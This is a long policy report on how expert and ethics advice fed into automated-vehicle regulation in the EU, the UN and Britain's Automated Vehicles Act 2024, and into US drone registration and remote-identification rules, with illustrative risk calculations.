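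The experts' first recommendation included a condition that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional traffic. The regulation lacks this condition and combines the risk to occupants and everyone else in one overall level. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the second guidance addendum by Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), reproduces a further test that risk must not rise in any safety-relevant scenario. This prevents a manufacturer from offsetting dangerous junctions with safe motorways. But within a single scenario, such as a left turn across a cycle lane, a large safety gain for occupants could still outweigh a small loss for cyclists.

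The experts also approached dilemmas differently from their German predecessors. They doubted that anyone could regulate exactly how a vehicle behaves in an unavoidable crash. They thought the behaviour could be ethical if it followed from how the vehicle distributes risk at all other times, in pursuit of safety and of equality between categories of road users.

### What approval authorities check

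A rule for crash software has little effect unless somebody checks the software against it. The 2024 guidance has appendices on traffic scenarios, safety targets, virtual testing and incident reports. Ciuffo and colleagues wrote that they included no guidance on the paragraph about emergencies, which contains the clauses on personal characteristics and people outside the vehicle. A first addendum in early 2025 dealt with safety management and remote operation, and a second later that year again left the emergency paragraph without guidance. Although the guidance is voluntary, this gap leaves authorities in different countries without a shared method for testing these clauses.

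The manufacturer's safety analysis must cover the decision process behind emergency manoeuvres, and the authority's inspectors may examine confidential material at the company's premises. They spot-check whether the safety argument is understandable and logical, and run some tests. An inspector could use a spot check to ask how the software ranks two evasive manoeuvres, but the guidance does not instruct inspectors to ask this.

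### The United Nations regulation

Most vehicle rules outside North America come from a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, in which governments negotiate common technical requirements. In June 2026 the forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that indexes UN vehicle documents.

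After the June vote on Regulation No. 185, the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty parties of the text on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one fifth object, the regulation will take effect when it is formally adopted, around the end of January 2027. Each country decides whether to write the global technical regulation into its national law. The law firm Sidley expects in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States almost certainly will not.

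Both texts rest on the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is free of unreasonable risk. According to the forum's session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. Sidley quotes two requirements on collisions from the January 2026 draft of the global technical regulation: the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when it cannot avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Neither requirement mentions personal characteristics, distinguishes people inside the vehicle from people outside, or specifies whose injuries count towards "severity" and how to add them up.

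If the final wording of No. 185 is equally general, the European ethics clauses could have less effect. The treaty provides for mutual recognition of approvals, so a manufacturer might prefer a UN approval to a European one. Much would depend on whether the EU kept its own clauses as an additional condition.

One ethical question did reach the negotiators in May 2026, about animals rather than dilemmas. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals' interests, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some wondered whether the change would require vehicles to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the matter to a later meeting. The proposal would not necessarily contradict the German commission's rule 7, which ranks people above animals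 but does not treat animals as debris.

A guidance document for both UN texts went to the forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026, according to a document list on GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It covers driving in critical situations, so a common interpretation of unavoidable collisions would fit well there. Government experts have also begun planning a second phase of rules for the years to 2028.

### Two technical standards

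ISO 39003, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2023, is the technical standard closest in subject to the ethics commissions' work. It gives guidance on ethical considerations for designers to take into account when they build the decision process for a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere. It does not prescribe a method or the outcome of any decision, so two manufacturers could both follow it and program opposite choices.

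IEEE 2846, published in 2022 by the standards association of the engineering society IEEE, is more technical and does not directly address dilemmas. It defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a safety model, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how quickly a pedestrian might change direction. It does not set numerical values for these assumptions.

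Choosing those numbers involves judging how much risk is acceptable. Suppose an automated car follows another at 50 kilometres an hour, reacts in half a second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If its designers assume that the car ahead will brake no harder than that, a gap of about 7 metres is enough. If they assume that it might brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 11 metres. The longer gap is safer, but it takes up more road and leaves room for other drivers to cut in.

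IEEE 2846 came from industry. Intel, whose subsidiary Mobileye had published a formal model of safe distances in 2017, led the working group. This explains the standard more directly than the work of any ethics commission does, although the standard serves the German rule that cars should drive defensively.

The phrase "positive balance of risks" in the German commission's report probably influenced engineers more than the report's rules for dilemmas. In 2019 eleven companies, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, published *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a joint paper on how to design and test automated cars. They made a "positive risk balance" compared with human driving their general aim. The wording is similar and specific enough to suggest that they borrowed it, but Daimler and Volkswagen both had people on the commission, so the companies may equally have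 brought the idea to it.

### A motion planner that distributes risk

Motion planning is the part of the software that chooses a vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have shown how ethical principles can enter this choice. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* in 2023, with open-source code. Their planner works in these steps:

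1. It generates many possible paths.
2. It predicts where other road users may be, including the uncertainty, and calculates the probability of a collision with each of them on each path.
3. It estimates how badly a collision would injure each person, using factors such as speed and mass.
4. It multiplies probability by harm to obtain a risk for every person, including the vehicle's own occupants.
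5. It rejects paths whose risk is above an acceptable maximum, gives the others a cost and looks for the lowest.

The planner's cost function combines several principles. It has terms for the total risk, inequality between people, and the position of whoever is worst off. The planner also accounts for who is responsible for a risk. The weights given to the terms express an ethical position in numbers.

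In a hypothetical case, a car is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. It can pass close to the cyclist or move out towards the oncoming car. The figures below are invented and far higher than in real traffic. They give risk in units of 0.00001, on a scale where certain death is 1. For example, a collision probability of 0.001 multiplied by a harm of 0.6 gives the cyclist a risk of 0.0006, or 60 units.

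| Risk | Pass close | Move out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 60 | 12 |
| Passenger of the automated car | 5 | 30 |
| Oncoming driver | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 72 |
| Inequality (sum of the differences between each pair) | 120 | 36 |
| Worst-off person | 60 | 30 |

A planner that minimises only total risk passes close, because the total is 65 for passing close and 72 for moving out. If all three principles have equal weight, their scores add up to 245 for passing close and 138 for moving out, so the planner moves out, which lowers the cyclist's risk and raises the risk to the people in the two cars. With the other two principles weighted equally, total risk would need about 89 per cent of the overall weight before the planner passed close.

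The inequality term can also produce a bad result. A third path that gave all three people a risk of 40 would have a total of 120, nearly twice that of passing close. But its inequality would be zero and its cost only 160, so the planner would rank it above passing close. Philosophers call this "levelling down", because the path achieves equality mainly by making people worse off. Waiting behind the cyclist is often better, since it might reduce everybody's risk to near zero and add only a few seconds to the trip. Without the limit on acceptable risk, a planner that also factors in speed could put the cyclist at greater risk to save those seconds.

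Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and analysed how the principles affected the risks to different road users. They describe the planner as in line with the European expert group's 20 recommendations. It is one of the clearest cases of ethics advice affecting working software, though it is still research software. The simulation results also depend on the planner's own estimates of harm and of other people's movements. Simulation can show how changing the weights shifts risk between people, but it cannot establish which weights are right.

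The planner is connected to the German commission by people as well as texts. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, and Poszler had both worked with a wider committee on guidelines for the car industry, published in *AI4People*. In these guidelines, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) cite the German rules when advising on licensing and on handing control back to a driver. They also agree that a responsible balancing of risks or estimated harm "should be permitted at any time".

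That position is more permissive than the German report's. Adding up risks lets a benefit to one person compensate for a danger to another, which resembles the offsetting of victims that the commissioners rejected. Supporters can answer that a small probability of injury differs from a certain death, and that every overtaking manoeuvre already shifts some risk between people. The planner's equality term brings it closer to meeting the commissioners' condition that such programming lower everyone's risk equally, but does not guarantee that it will.

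### Vehicles on the road

The public can learn very little from an approval about how a vehicle distributes risk. The European application form has headings for emergency operation, the safety concept and test results, but none for how the vehicle treats different people in a collision. The manufacturer declares that the system is free of unreasonable risks and keeps the most sensitive analysis on its own premises. MOIA has test shuttles on the road, but this is not evidence that anyone changed their software because of the ethics rules.

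The influence of the ban on weighing personal characteristics is particularly hard to trace in a car's design. A car that classifies people only as pedestrians, cyclists or vehicle occupants, and never estimates age or sex, complies without any special module. Its engineers may have followed the rule, or they may have had no reason to collect the information. Better evidence would be a design specification that cites the rule, or a test in which engineers replace an adult with a child and confirm that the emergency choice stays the same.

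Under the EU regulation, the data recorder must store events such as the start of emergency operation and a detected collision, with the time, the position and the software version. It does not have to store the alternative paths that the planner rejected or the risks the planner assigned to them. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues suggested that each country consider naming an organisation with the right to inspect a vehicle's code and data after a fatal crash. The German commission had similarly wanted an independent agency to learn from accidents.

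Developers do publish results, which can show who benefits even when the design is secret. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at the American robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless operation with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with injured cyclists. These are the company's own calculations, and they cover driving in American cities, not under the German or European rules. They come close to the separate comparison for each category of road user that the European expert group wanted, but they do not show how the software would choose between two people.

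### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

Many engineers regard the debate about unavoidable accidents as a distraction. A true dilemma arises only when a vehicle detects a danger too late to stop but early enough to steer, every available path threatens somebody's life, and the vehicle can determine all this with some confidence. Such situations are rare, and better sensors and lower speeds make them rarer. Kriebitz and colleagues report that researchers on the ethics of automated driving have themselves turned towards risk management, including the distance a vehicle keeps from cyclists and lorries.

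Simple arithmetic supports this view. If a fleet overtakes cyclists a million times and a slightly narrower gap raises the probability of a collision from one to two in 100,000, ten more cyclists are hit. The same fleet might never have to choose between one life and two. Traffic law already settles part of how to overtake. German drivers must leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres in town and 2 metres elsewhere, and the EU regulation obliges automated vehicles to obey national traffic rules. But the law does not specify how long to wait behind the cyclist or how far to move towards oncoming traffic.

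The engineers' argument is a good reason for legislators to give everyday risk more attention. It is a weaker reason to leave dilemmas unregulated, because software will do something in a rare emergency whether or not anyone has thought about it. Managing everyday risk also involves an ethical choice about how much delay a cyclist's safety is worth, and at present the manufacturer usually makes it.

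Newer software may make such decisions harder to find. Some developers use a single AI model for the whole task, from the camera image to the steering. Japan presented a paper on these "end-to-end" systems to the UN experts in October 2026. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese experts see benefits in flexibility and cost, but worry that the systems' decisions are hard to understand and reproduce, and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. A regulator could inspect or prescribe the explicit weights in the Munich planner, but in an end-to-end system the balance between a cyclist and a passenger comes from training, and there may be no separate number to change.

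Regulators could still measure how such a system behaves. At the same October meeting, the European Commission presented research on safety indicators, which count near misses and risky behaviour as well as crashes. Its researchers tested how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving, using American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. If authorities collected comparable measures separately for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle occupants, they could see whether a fleet was shifting everyday risk from one group to another, even without access to its code.

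## Britain's Law Commissions and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024

In 2018 the British government's expert unit on automated vehicles, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, asked the Law Commission for England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on these vehicles. Both commissions are permanent law reform bodies. The Centre wanted to know who counted as the driver, who was liable when a person and a system shared control, whether new criminal offences were needed, and how to protect other road users.

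The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission kept to questions of law. Their joint report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), said it was "not our role to consider whether vehicle automation is desirable". The government also kept privacy, hacking and land use largely out of the review, although the German ethics commission had written rules on privacy and hacking.

The commissioners consulted the public in November 2018, October 2019 and December 2020. They received 404 written responses, held more than 350 meetings, and changed some of their proposals as a result. For example, they had planned a separate licence for driverless passenger services, but many respondents found the distinction between passenger and freight vehicles too complex, so the commissioners replaced it with one licence for every vehicle with no responsible person on board. Their report of January 2022 contained 75 recommendations.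 The government responded in August 2022, a bill reached the House of Lords in November 2023, and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* received royal assent on 20 May 2024.

### Who answers for the driving

The commissioners' central proposal was to draw a clear legal line between technology that assists a driver and technology that replaces one. People find it hard to monitor a machine passively and respond poorly once their attention has wandered, so the commissioners did not want the law to blame somebody for missing a danger while the car drove itself. They rejected the German rule that the person in the driving seat must react to "obvious circumstances", because somebody whom the law had excused from paying attention would still have to notice those circumstances.

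Under section 1 of the act, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if one of its features can drive it safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it in case they need to step in immediately. The transport secretary applies the test for particular places and conditions, so a car might pass on motorways but fail in towns.

Authorisation changes who is responsible. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the vehicle drives. This company must have a good reputation and sound finances. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. A user-in-charge must still be awake and fit to drive, and is still responsible for duties such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

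The car may also issue a "transition demand", a signal to take over within a set time. The commissioners wanted the signal to include vibration, so that a deaf person looking away from the dashboard would notice it. The act leaves out vibration, but it requires ministers to aim for a signal that any lawful user-in-charge can perceive, enough time to respond, and a vehicle that can deal safely with a failure to respond.

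The commissioners used a speeding car to show how enforcement would work. A camera records a vehicle doing 37 miles an hour in a 30 zone, and the police write to its registered keeper. If the keeper replies that the car was driving itself, the police pass the case to a regulator, who asks the company how and why it happened. The regulator can then issue a warning, impose a civil penalty or, in extreme cases, withdraw the authorisation. The commissioners opposed automatic fines because they wanted companies to find and correct the fault. The act gives these powers to the transport secretary and makes it a crime for a company to withhold information the secretary has demanded or to supply false information.

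For vehicles carrying nobody who could take over, the commissioners wanted a licensed operator to respond to breakdowns and collisions, usually from a control centre. They also proposed two marketing offences, one for describing a system as self-driving without authorisation and one for misleading drivers into thinking they need not watch the road. The act contains both offences, which apply to sellers anywhere in the world who can expect British users to see the claim.

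### What ministers and Parliament changed

| The commissioners' proposal | What the act provides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test for self-driving | Section 1 | Carried over |
| A company responsible for how the vehicle drives | Section 6 | Carried over |
| Immunity for the user-in-charge | Section 47 | Carried over |
| Licensed operators for vehicles without a user-in-charge | Section 12, a power to set up licensing | Carried over, with the details left to regulations |
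| Two marketing offences | Sections 78 and 79 | Carried over |
| Independent investigation of serious collisions | Inspectors who look for causes and do not assign blame | Carried over |
| A measurable safety standard | A "statement of safety principles", which both Houses must approve | Changed |
| An equality impact assessment from each applicant | A general power to set requirements | Left to regulations |
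| Basic driving data kept for 39 months for insurance claims | A general power to require data collection and sharing | Left to regulations |
| A statutory accessibility panel and a forum on road rules | Neither appears in the official overview of the act | Apparently omitted |
| No proposal | Speed limits, bus lanes and other traffic orders in a common digital format | Added |

The inspectors resemble the accident agency that the German ethics commission asked for but did not get. The accessibility panel would have assessed each driverless passenger service before it received a permit, and checked that disabled people had helped to design it. Ministers can still create the panel or the forum without a statute, but the overview lists no duty to do so.

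The most important change is to the safety standard. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had asked consultees about three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault for an accident, or safer than the average driver. Consultees disagreed, and some wanted a stricter standard than any of the three. The commissions concluded that the choice depends on what risks the public will accept, called this "essentially a political question", and left it to ministers, but insisted that the standard be measurable. In 2022 the government chose the competent and careful driver. The act uses the same benchmark, but as an aim for a set of principles.

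### The official acknowledgement

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) begin by stating that the act "implements the recommendations" of the Law Commissions' review. This is the clearest official acknowledgement in any of the seven strands. The German government credited its ethics commission with one clause of the 2021 law, whereas the British notes link the commissioners' advice to provisions throughout the act.

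The word "implements" is a little too strong. Later in the same notes, the department writes that the act "largely reflects" the recommendations, the phrase that best fits the table. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, from June 2025, says the act "adopts many of" them. The notes also describe the commissioners as recommending "safety principles", when they recommended a safety standard.

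The shared vocabulary is strong evidence too, because the commissioners coined the terms "user-in-charge", "no-user-in-charge" and "authorised self-driving entity". The term "transition demand" is weaker evidence, because it also appears in an earlier United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems.

The main rival explanation is that the government intended to legislate anyway. An act of 2018 had already defined self-driving and required insurers to compensate victims directly, and the commissioners recommended keeping most of it. The government's unit had asked for a review of automated vehicles "with a view to enabling their safe deployment", and in the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* the transport minister Trudy Harrison said her department had funded the review. Some statute on driverless cars would probably have passed without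 the commissioners, but they shaped who is responsible under it, who is immune and what the regulator can do. Ministers had set the question, so they did not need to pick sympathetic members to get advice they could use.

### The careful and competent driver

Much of the regime depends on rules that ministers have yet to make. The bill contained 35 powers to make further rules, according to *Automated Vehicles Act*, a briefing note by the law firm Kennedys. The commissioners had favoured this flexibility because they were designing law for an industry that barely existed.

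The largest gap is in the definition of "safely". Under the act, a vehicle drives safely if it drives to "an acceptably safe standard", which the transport secretary judges with particular regard to the statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle under the act until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement.

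The government published its draft safety principles on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles. Most describe ordinary good driving, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. The draft sets the safety standard at that of careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the act allows.

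That standard is still higher than average human driving, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. As an invented example, if such drivers covered a tenth of all miles and caused half of all crashes, the remaining drivers would cause the other half over nine tenths of the miles. A vehicle that matched the remaining drivers would crash about 44 per cent less often per mile than the average driver. The result changes with the definition of a careful driver. The draft comes closest to a definition in its tenth principle, which requires comparisons with British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

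The Department for Transport gives three reasons for not setting a benchmark higher than "careful and competent". The forthcoming UN regulation has the same benchmark, nobody has defined a higher one, and a stricter rule could delay vehicles that would save lives. The second reason is weak, because the department admits that its 2025 call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either. Some respondents thought the benchmark unambitious. In the department's summary of responses, several argue that the public expects far more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, and compare the vehicles with trains and aircraft.

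The draft also has no numerical target. The department argues that early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically reliable results, which is reasonable, since measuring a fatality rate takes years even with a large fleet. Assessors will instead look for careful and competent behaviour, which the department assumes will lead to fewer casualties. But the department also warns in the consultation paper that automated vehicles may introduce risks that human drivers do not, and a test modelled on good human driving could miss them. The transport secretary must report every year on how the authorised fleet performs, so poor results should eventually become visible, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

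### Fairness and explainability

The commissioners thought it important that automated vehicles should not increase the risk to particular groups of road users. While the bill was before Parliament, the government promised a principle on equality and fairness, as the transport safety group PACTS (2024) noted in a briefing. Principle 6 of the draft requires vehicles to improve road safety "for all" and to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 calls for particular care around people most at risk, including cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

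The word "disproportionate" weakens the protection. Suppose that human drivers injure 70 car occupants, 20 pedestrians and 10 cyclists in a town each year, and that automated vehicles doing the same driving would injure 35, 15 and 13. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 63, but injuries to cyclists would rise by 30 per cent. The commissioners' position rules this out, whereas principle 6 rules it out only if the rise is "disproportionate", which the draft does not define. Elsewhere in the consultation paper, the department takes the stricter view that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. It could bring principle 6 into line with that view by deleting "disproportionate".

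The department's breakdown of the 80 responses to the 2025 call for evidence includes no disability group. The commissioners had given wheelchairs as an example of something developers might fail to test, and that risk was one reason for their equality impact assessment.

The draft has no principle on explainability, the ability to give an understandable reason for what the software did. The department believes other parts of the regulatory framework can deal with this better. It takes the same view of cybersecurity, but names a document setting out its approach only for cybersecurity. The act lets officials demand documents and interviews to find out how or why a vehicle broke a traffic rule. But a company can hand over everything it has and still be unable to explain a decision, especially if a single AI model does all the driving.

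The draft principles also leave open the crash dilemmas that the German commission considered. They say a vehicle in a dangerous situation should "seek to minimise the potential for harm". Read literally, that could favour swerving into one bystander to save two people in the road, which the German commissioners refused to allow. The department was probably thinking of braking and steering in ordinary emergencies. But the draft does not mention offsetting one life against another or forbid choosing between people by age or sex in an unavoidable crash.

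### Whether an act still waiting for its rules counts

When the act passed, the government thought self-driving vehicles might be on the roads by 2026, according to the Law Commission's *The Automated Vehicles Bill has completed its passage through Parliament*. The timetable has since changed. Lightwood (2026), a transport minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the vote on the principles should take place in 2027. The full framework should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a ministerial letter, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

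Local politicians are taking up questions outside the commissioners' remit. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, covers congestion and job losses among taxi and private hire drivers as well as safety. Such views could affect whether taxi-like services operate, because the commissioners wanted these services to need the local licensing authority's consent.

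Arguably, none of this yet amounts to an implemented recommendation. The official online text still marks parts of the act as prospective, meaning that they are not in force or that their final wording has no start date. No company can yet hold an authorisation under the act, so no user-in-charge can rely on the immunity that comes with one. Courts cannot enforce provisions until they come into force, and a government can delay that for years.

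The 2018 act makes the objection harder to dismiss. It required the transport secretary to keep a list of vehicles that could lawfully drive themselves, and the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) reported in June 2026 that the list was still empty. If the new regime also went unused, the Law Commission could still count the statute as a success, but its recommendations would have changed nothing on the road.

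There are good reasons to expect more this time. The act had cross-party support, and the government that took office in July 2024 has continued the work. The act has already obliged officials to consult road users, safety groups and industry on the principles. Repealing it would take another act of Parliament, whereas a minister can drop an ethics commission's report without any formal step. As of December 2026, Parliament has enacted most of the commissioners' design, but the authorisation system at its centre is not yet operating. The level of safety, which the commissioners left ministers to decide in 2022, is still only a proposal.

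## Civilian drones in the United States: binding registration and voluntary privacy rules

In 2015 the American government began seeking agreement on how owners should register civilian drones and how operators should treat other people's privacy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, put the registration question to a task force and published a binding rule eight weeks later. The Commerce Department brought companies and campaign groups together to discuss privacy, and after 13 months many of them agreed on a set of voluntary practices. Drone manufacturers took part in both processes.

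### The registration task force

Drones were alarming pilots and firefighters. In the resulting rule, *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft*, the FAA (2015) counted 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014 and 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015. In June 2015, a drone near a wildfire in California grounded firefighting aircraft for two and a half hours. The FAA expected Americans to buy 1.6 million drones for recreation that year, about half of them in the last quarter, and many buyers would know nothing about aviation rules.

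Federal law already required owners to register an aircraft before flying it. The only way to register was on paper, which took about 22 working days, and the FAA had not applied this procedure to hobbyists. On 19 October 2015 the transport secretary and the head of the FAA announced that the requirement covered all drones, including model aircraft. The FAA chartered the task force the next day, after the decision to require registration had been made, so its members could influence only how registration would work.

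The members came from drone manufacturers, retailers, law enforcement and trade groups for both manned and unmanned aviation. The FAA asked them which drones owners should have to register, how the process should work, and how an owner should mark a drone and prove its registration. They reported on 21 November. The FAA published its rule on 16 December, and it took effect five days later. Agencies normally publish a proposal and invite comments before they issue a rule, but the FAA skipped this step under an exception for "good cause". It argued that delay would be dangerous because about 800,000 new drones were arriving in a single quarter.

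| Subject | Task force, November 2015 | FAA rule, December 2015 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones covered | Above 250 grams and under 55 pounds, flown outdoors | The same | Kept |
| Minimum age | 13 | 13; an older person registers for a younger owner | Kept |
| When to register | Before flight, not at the point of sale | The same | Kept |
| One number per owner | For everyone | For hobbyists only; other users register each aircraft | Partly kept |
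| Contact details | Name and street address; email optional | Email compulsory too | Changed |
| Serial number | Optional | Not collected from hobbyists; compulsory for others if available | Changed |
| Fee | None | $5 every three years, per hobbyist or per commercial aircraft | Rejected |
| Citizenship | No requirement | Limits set by statute, but foreign hobbyists may use the same online process | Rejected in law, largely met for hobbyists |

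The task force had presented its recommendations as a single package and warned that some members might withdraw their support if anything was changed. The FAA changed several of them anyway. It could not drop the fee, because a statute requires it to recover the cost of registration. The task force had foreseen this and suggested a fee of a tenth of a cent. The FAA also made an email address compulsory, because it needed one to set up an online account, deliver the certificate and send safety information.

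The weight threshold is the best evidence that the task force influenced the rule. Earlier in 2015 the FAA had considered a special category for "micro" drones of up to 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), and members of the public had suggested thresholds from 60 grams to more than 100 pounds. The task force recommended 250 grams, and the FAA wrote that it was adopting that recommendation. The minimum age of 13 is much weaker evidence. The FAA would probably have chosen it without advice, because a federal law on children's privacy restricts websites that collect personal data from children under 13. Neither the task force nor the FAA made shops register buyers, because the registration law applies to flying an aircraft and not to selling one.

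### Why 250 grams

The task force tried to estimate how often a falling drone would kill someone on the ground. It considered how often a drone fails in flight, how likely a falling drone is to hit a person in a crowded city, how many people there have no protection overhead, and how likely the impact is to kill.

To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose a drone fails once in 100 flight hours, one falling drone in 10,000 hits an unprotected person, and one such impact in 20 is fatal. Multiplying the three gives one death in 20 million flight hours, or five per 100 million. The task force's estimate for a 250-gram drone was similar, at 4.7 deaths per 100 million hours. It noted that the acceptable level for commercial air transport is around one in a billion, which is almost 50 times lower.

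Weight matters because a heavier object hits harder. Ignoring air resistance, which would lower both figures, a 250-gram drone falling from 500 feet would land with about 370 joules of energy, and a 2-kilogram drone with eight times as much. The task force also considered speed, cameras, satellite navigation and the ability to fly out of the operator's sight, but preferred to use weight alone because owners could easily understand it. The FAA agreed that combining weight with other factors would confuse people.

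The calculation left out collisions with aircraft, although many of the incidents that had worried the FAA involved drones near aircraft. The task force had no data on what happens when a drone hits an engine, propeller or rotor, which made its members from manned aviation uneasy. Others pointed out that in 25 years of records, birds averaging four pounds had very rarely caused fatal accidents, and they urged the FAA to choose a weight with a similar risk. The threshold was therefore partly a compromise between interest groups, as the FAA acknowledged when it wrote that the recommendation "strikes a balance between many stakeholders".

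Weight also has little to do with privacy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, opposed any exemption for small drones because they can more easily spy on people unnoticed. It wanted owners to disclose their drones' cameras and other sensors when they registered, and drones to broadcast their capabilities and registration number in flight. The FAA replied that the Commerce Department's process would deal with privacy.

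### Taylor v. Huerta and the return of the rule

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule in court and argued the case himself. In 2012 Congress had prohibited the FAA from making "any rule or regulation" about model aircraft. The FAA's two main arguments were that it was only beginning to enforce an old duty to register, and that the rule served the 2012 act's general aim of improving aviation safety.

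The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments on 19 May 2017. Kavanaugh (2017) wrote for the court in *Taylor v. Huerta* that the rule created a new registration process, with fees and with penalties of up to three years in prison, for people who had never had to deal with the FAA. The court accepted that registration might well make flying safer, but said only Congress could lift its own prohibition. The court struck down the rule for model aircraft and left it in place for commercial drones.

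Congress restored the rule in the annual defence act in December 2017. *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Garland, 2018), an opinion on a second challenge by Taylor, also narrowed the effect of the earlier decision. The 2012 prohibition protected only hobbyists who met five conditions, including following the safety guidelines of a national model flying organisation, so the FAA could regulate everybody else who flew for fun. Congress repealed the prohibition in 2018.

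About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by the time of the 2017 ruling, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knew how many people owned a drone heavy enough to require registration. The FAA had forecast sales of 3.5 million recreational drones in 2015 and 2016 together. If the forecast was right, registered owners would have had to buy four or five drones each, on average, to account for all of them. Some of those drones must have weighed less than 250 grams, stayed indoors or broken early, so the compliance rate could be much higher than the forecast suggests.

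The threshold also affected what manufacturers built. In 2019 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, launched the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams. DJI had little reason to choose that weight except to stay under a 250-gram legal limit, though American registration was probably not the only reason, since several other countries had also begun to draw a line at 250 grams.

### Remote identification

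A registration number on a drone helps investigators only after somebody has recovered the drone, as several people pointed out in 2015. Police and security agencies soon wanted to identify drones in the air. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to bring industry together to develop standards for remote identification, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FAA Releases Remote ID ARC Report and Recommendations* (2017). The FAA set up a second rulemaking committee in mid-2017 and released the committee's report that December.

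The committee was more divided than the task force. Fewer than half of its voting members actively supported its most controversial recommendation, to exempt model aircraft, according to Hogan Lovells (2017), a law firm that favoured remote identification as essential to the commercial drone industry. The FAA did not adopt the exemption. Its *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021) states that every drone that must be registered must also identify itself. The FAA made a smaller concession to hobbyists, who may fly without identification equipment at sites it has approved, many of which belong to model flying clubs.

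Under this decision, the 250-gram registration threshold also determined which recreational drones needed a transmitter. Five years earlier, all members of the 2015 task force had agreed that the FAA should use the threshold only for registration, unless safety concerns required otherwise. Commercial operators have to register lighter drones as well, so the threshold makes no difference to them.

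The FAA had also proposed that drones send their identity over the internet, but dropped this from the final rule. Reichmann (2021), in *Network Remote ID Notable Exclusion from FAA UAS Rules*, reports that the agency cited security, privacy, patchy connections and regulatory difficulties. Drones instead broadcast their identity and position by radio, probably over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, to anyone nearby with a suitable receiver. Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent, opposed the change. Supporters of the internet method argued that leaving it out created its own privacy problems and would hold back innovation.

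The rule changed both a technical standard and the design of drones. ASTM International, a standards body, wrote a specification for the broadcast, and in August 2022 the FAA accepted it, with some additions, as a way for manufacturers to comply. According to Sheppard Mullin's *New Rules Governing Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, a law firm's summary, manufacturers had 18 months to build the capability into their drones and operators had 30 months to comply. In *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the FAA set the deadlines at 16 September 2022 and 16 September 2023. It later delayed enforcing the second deadline by six months, partly because add-on transmitters for older drones were hard to find.

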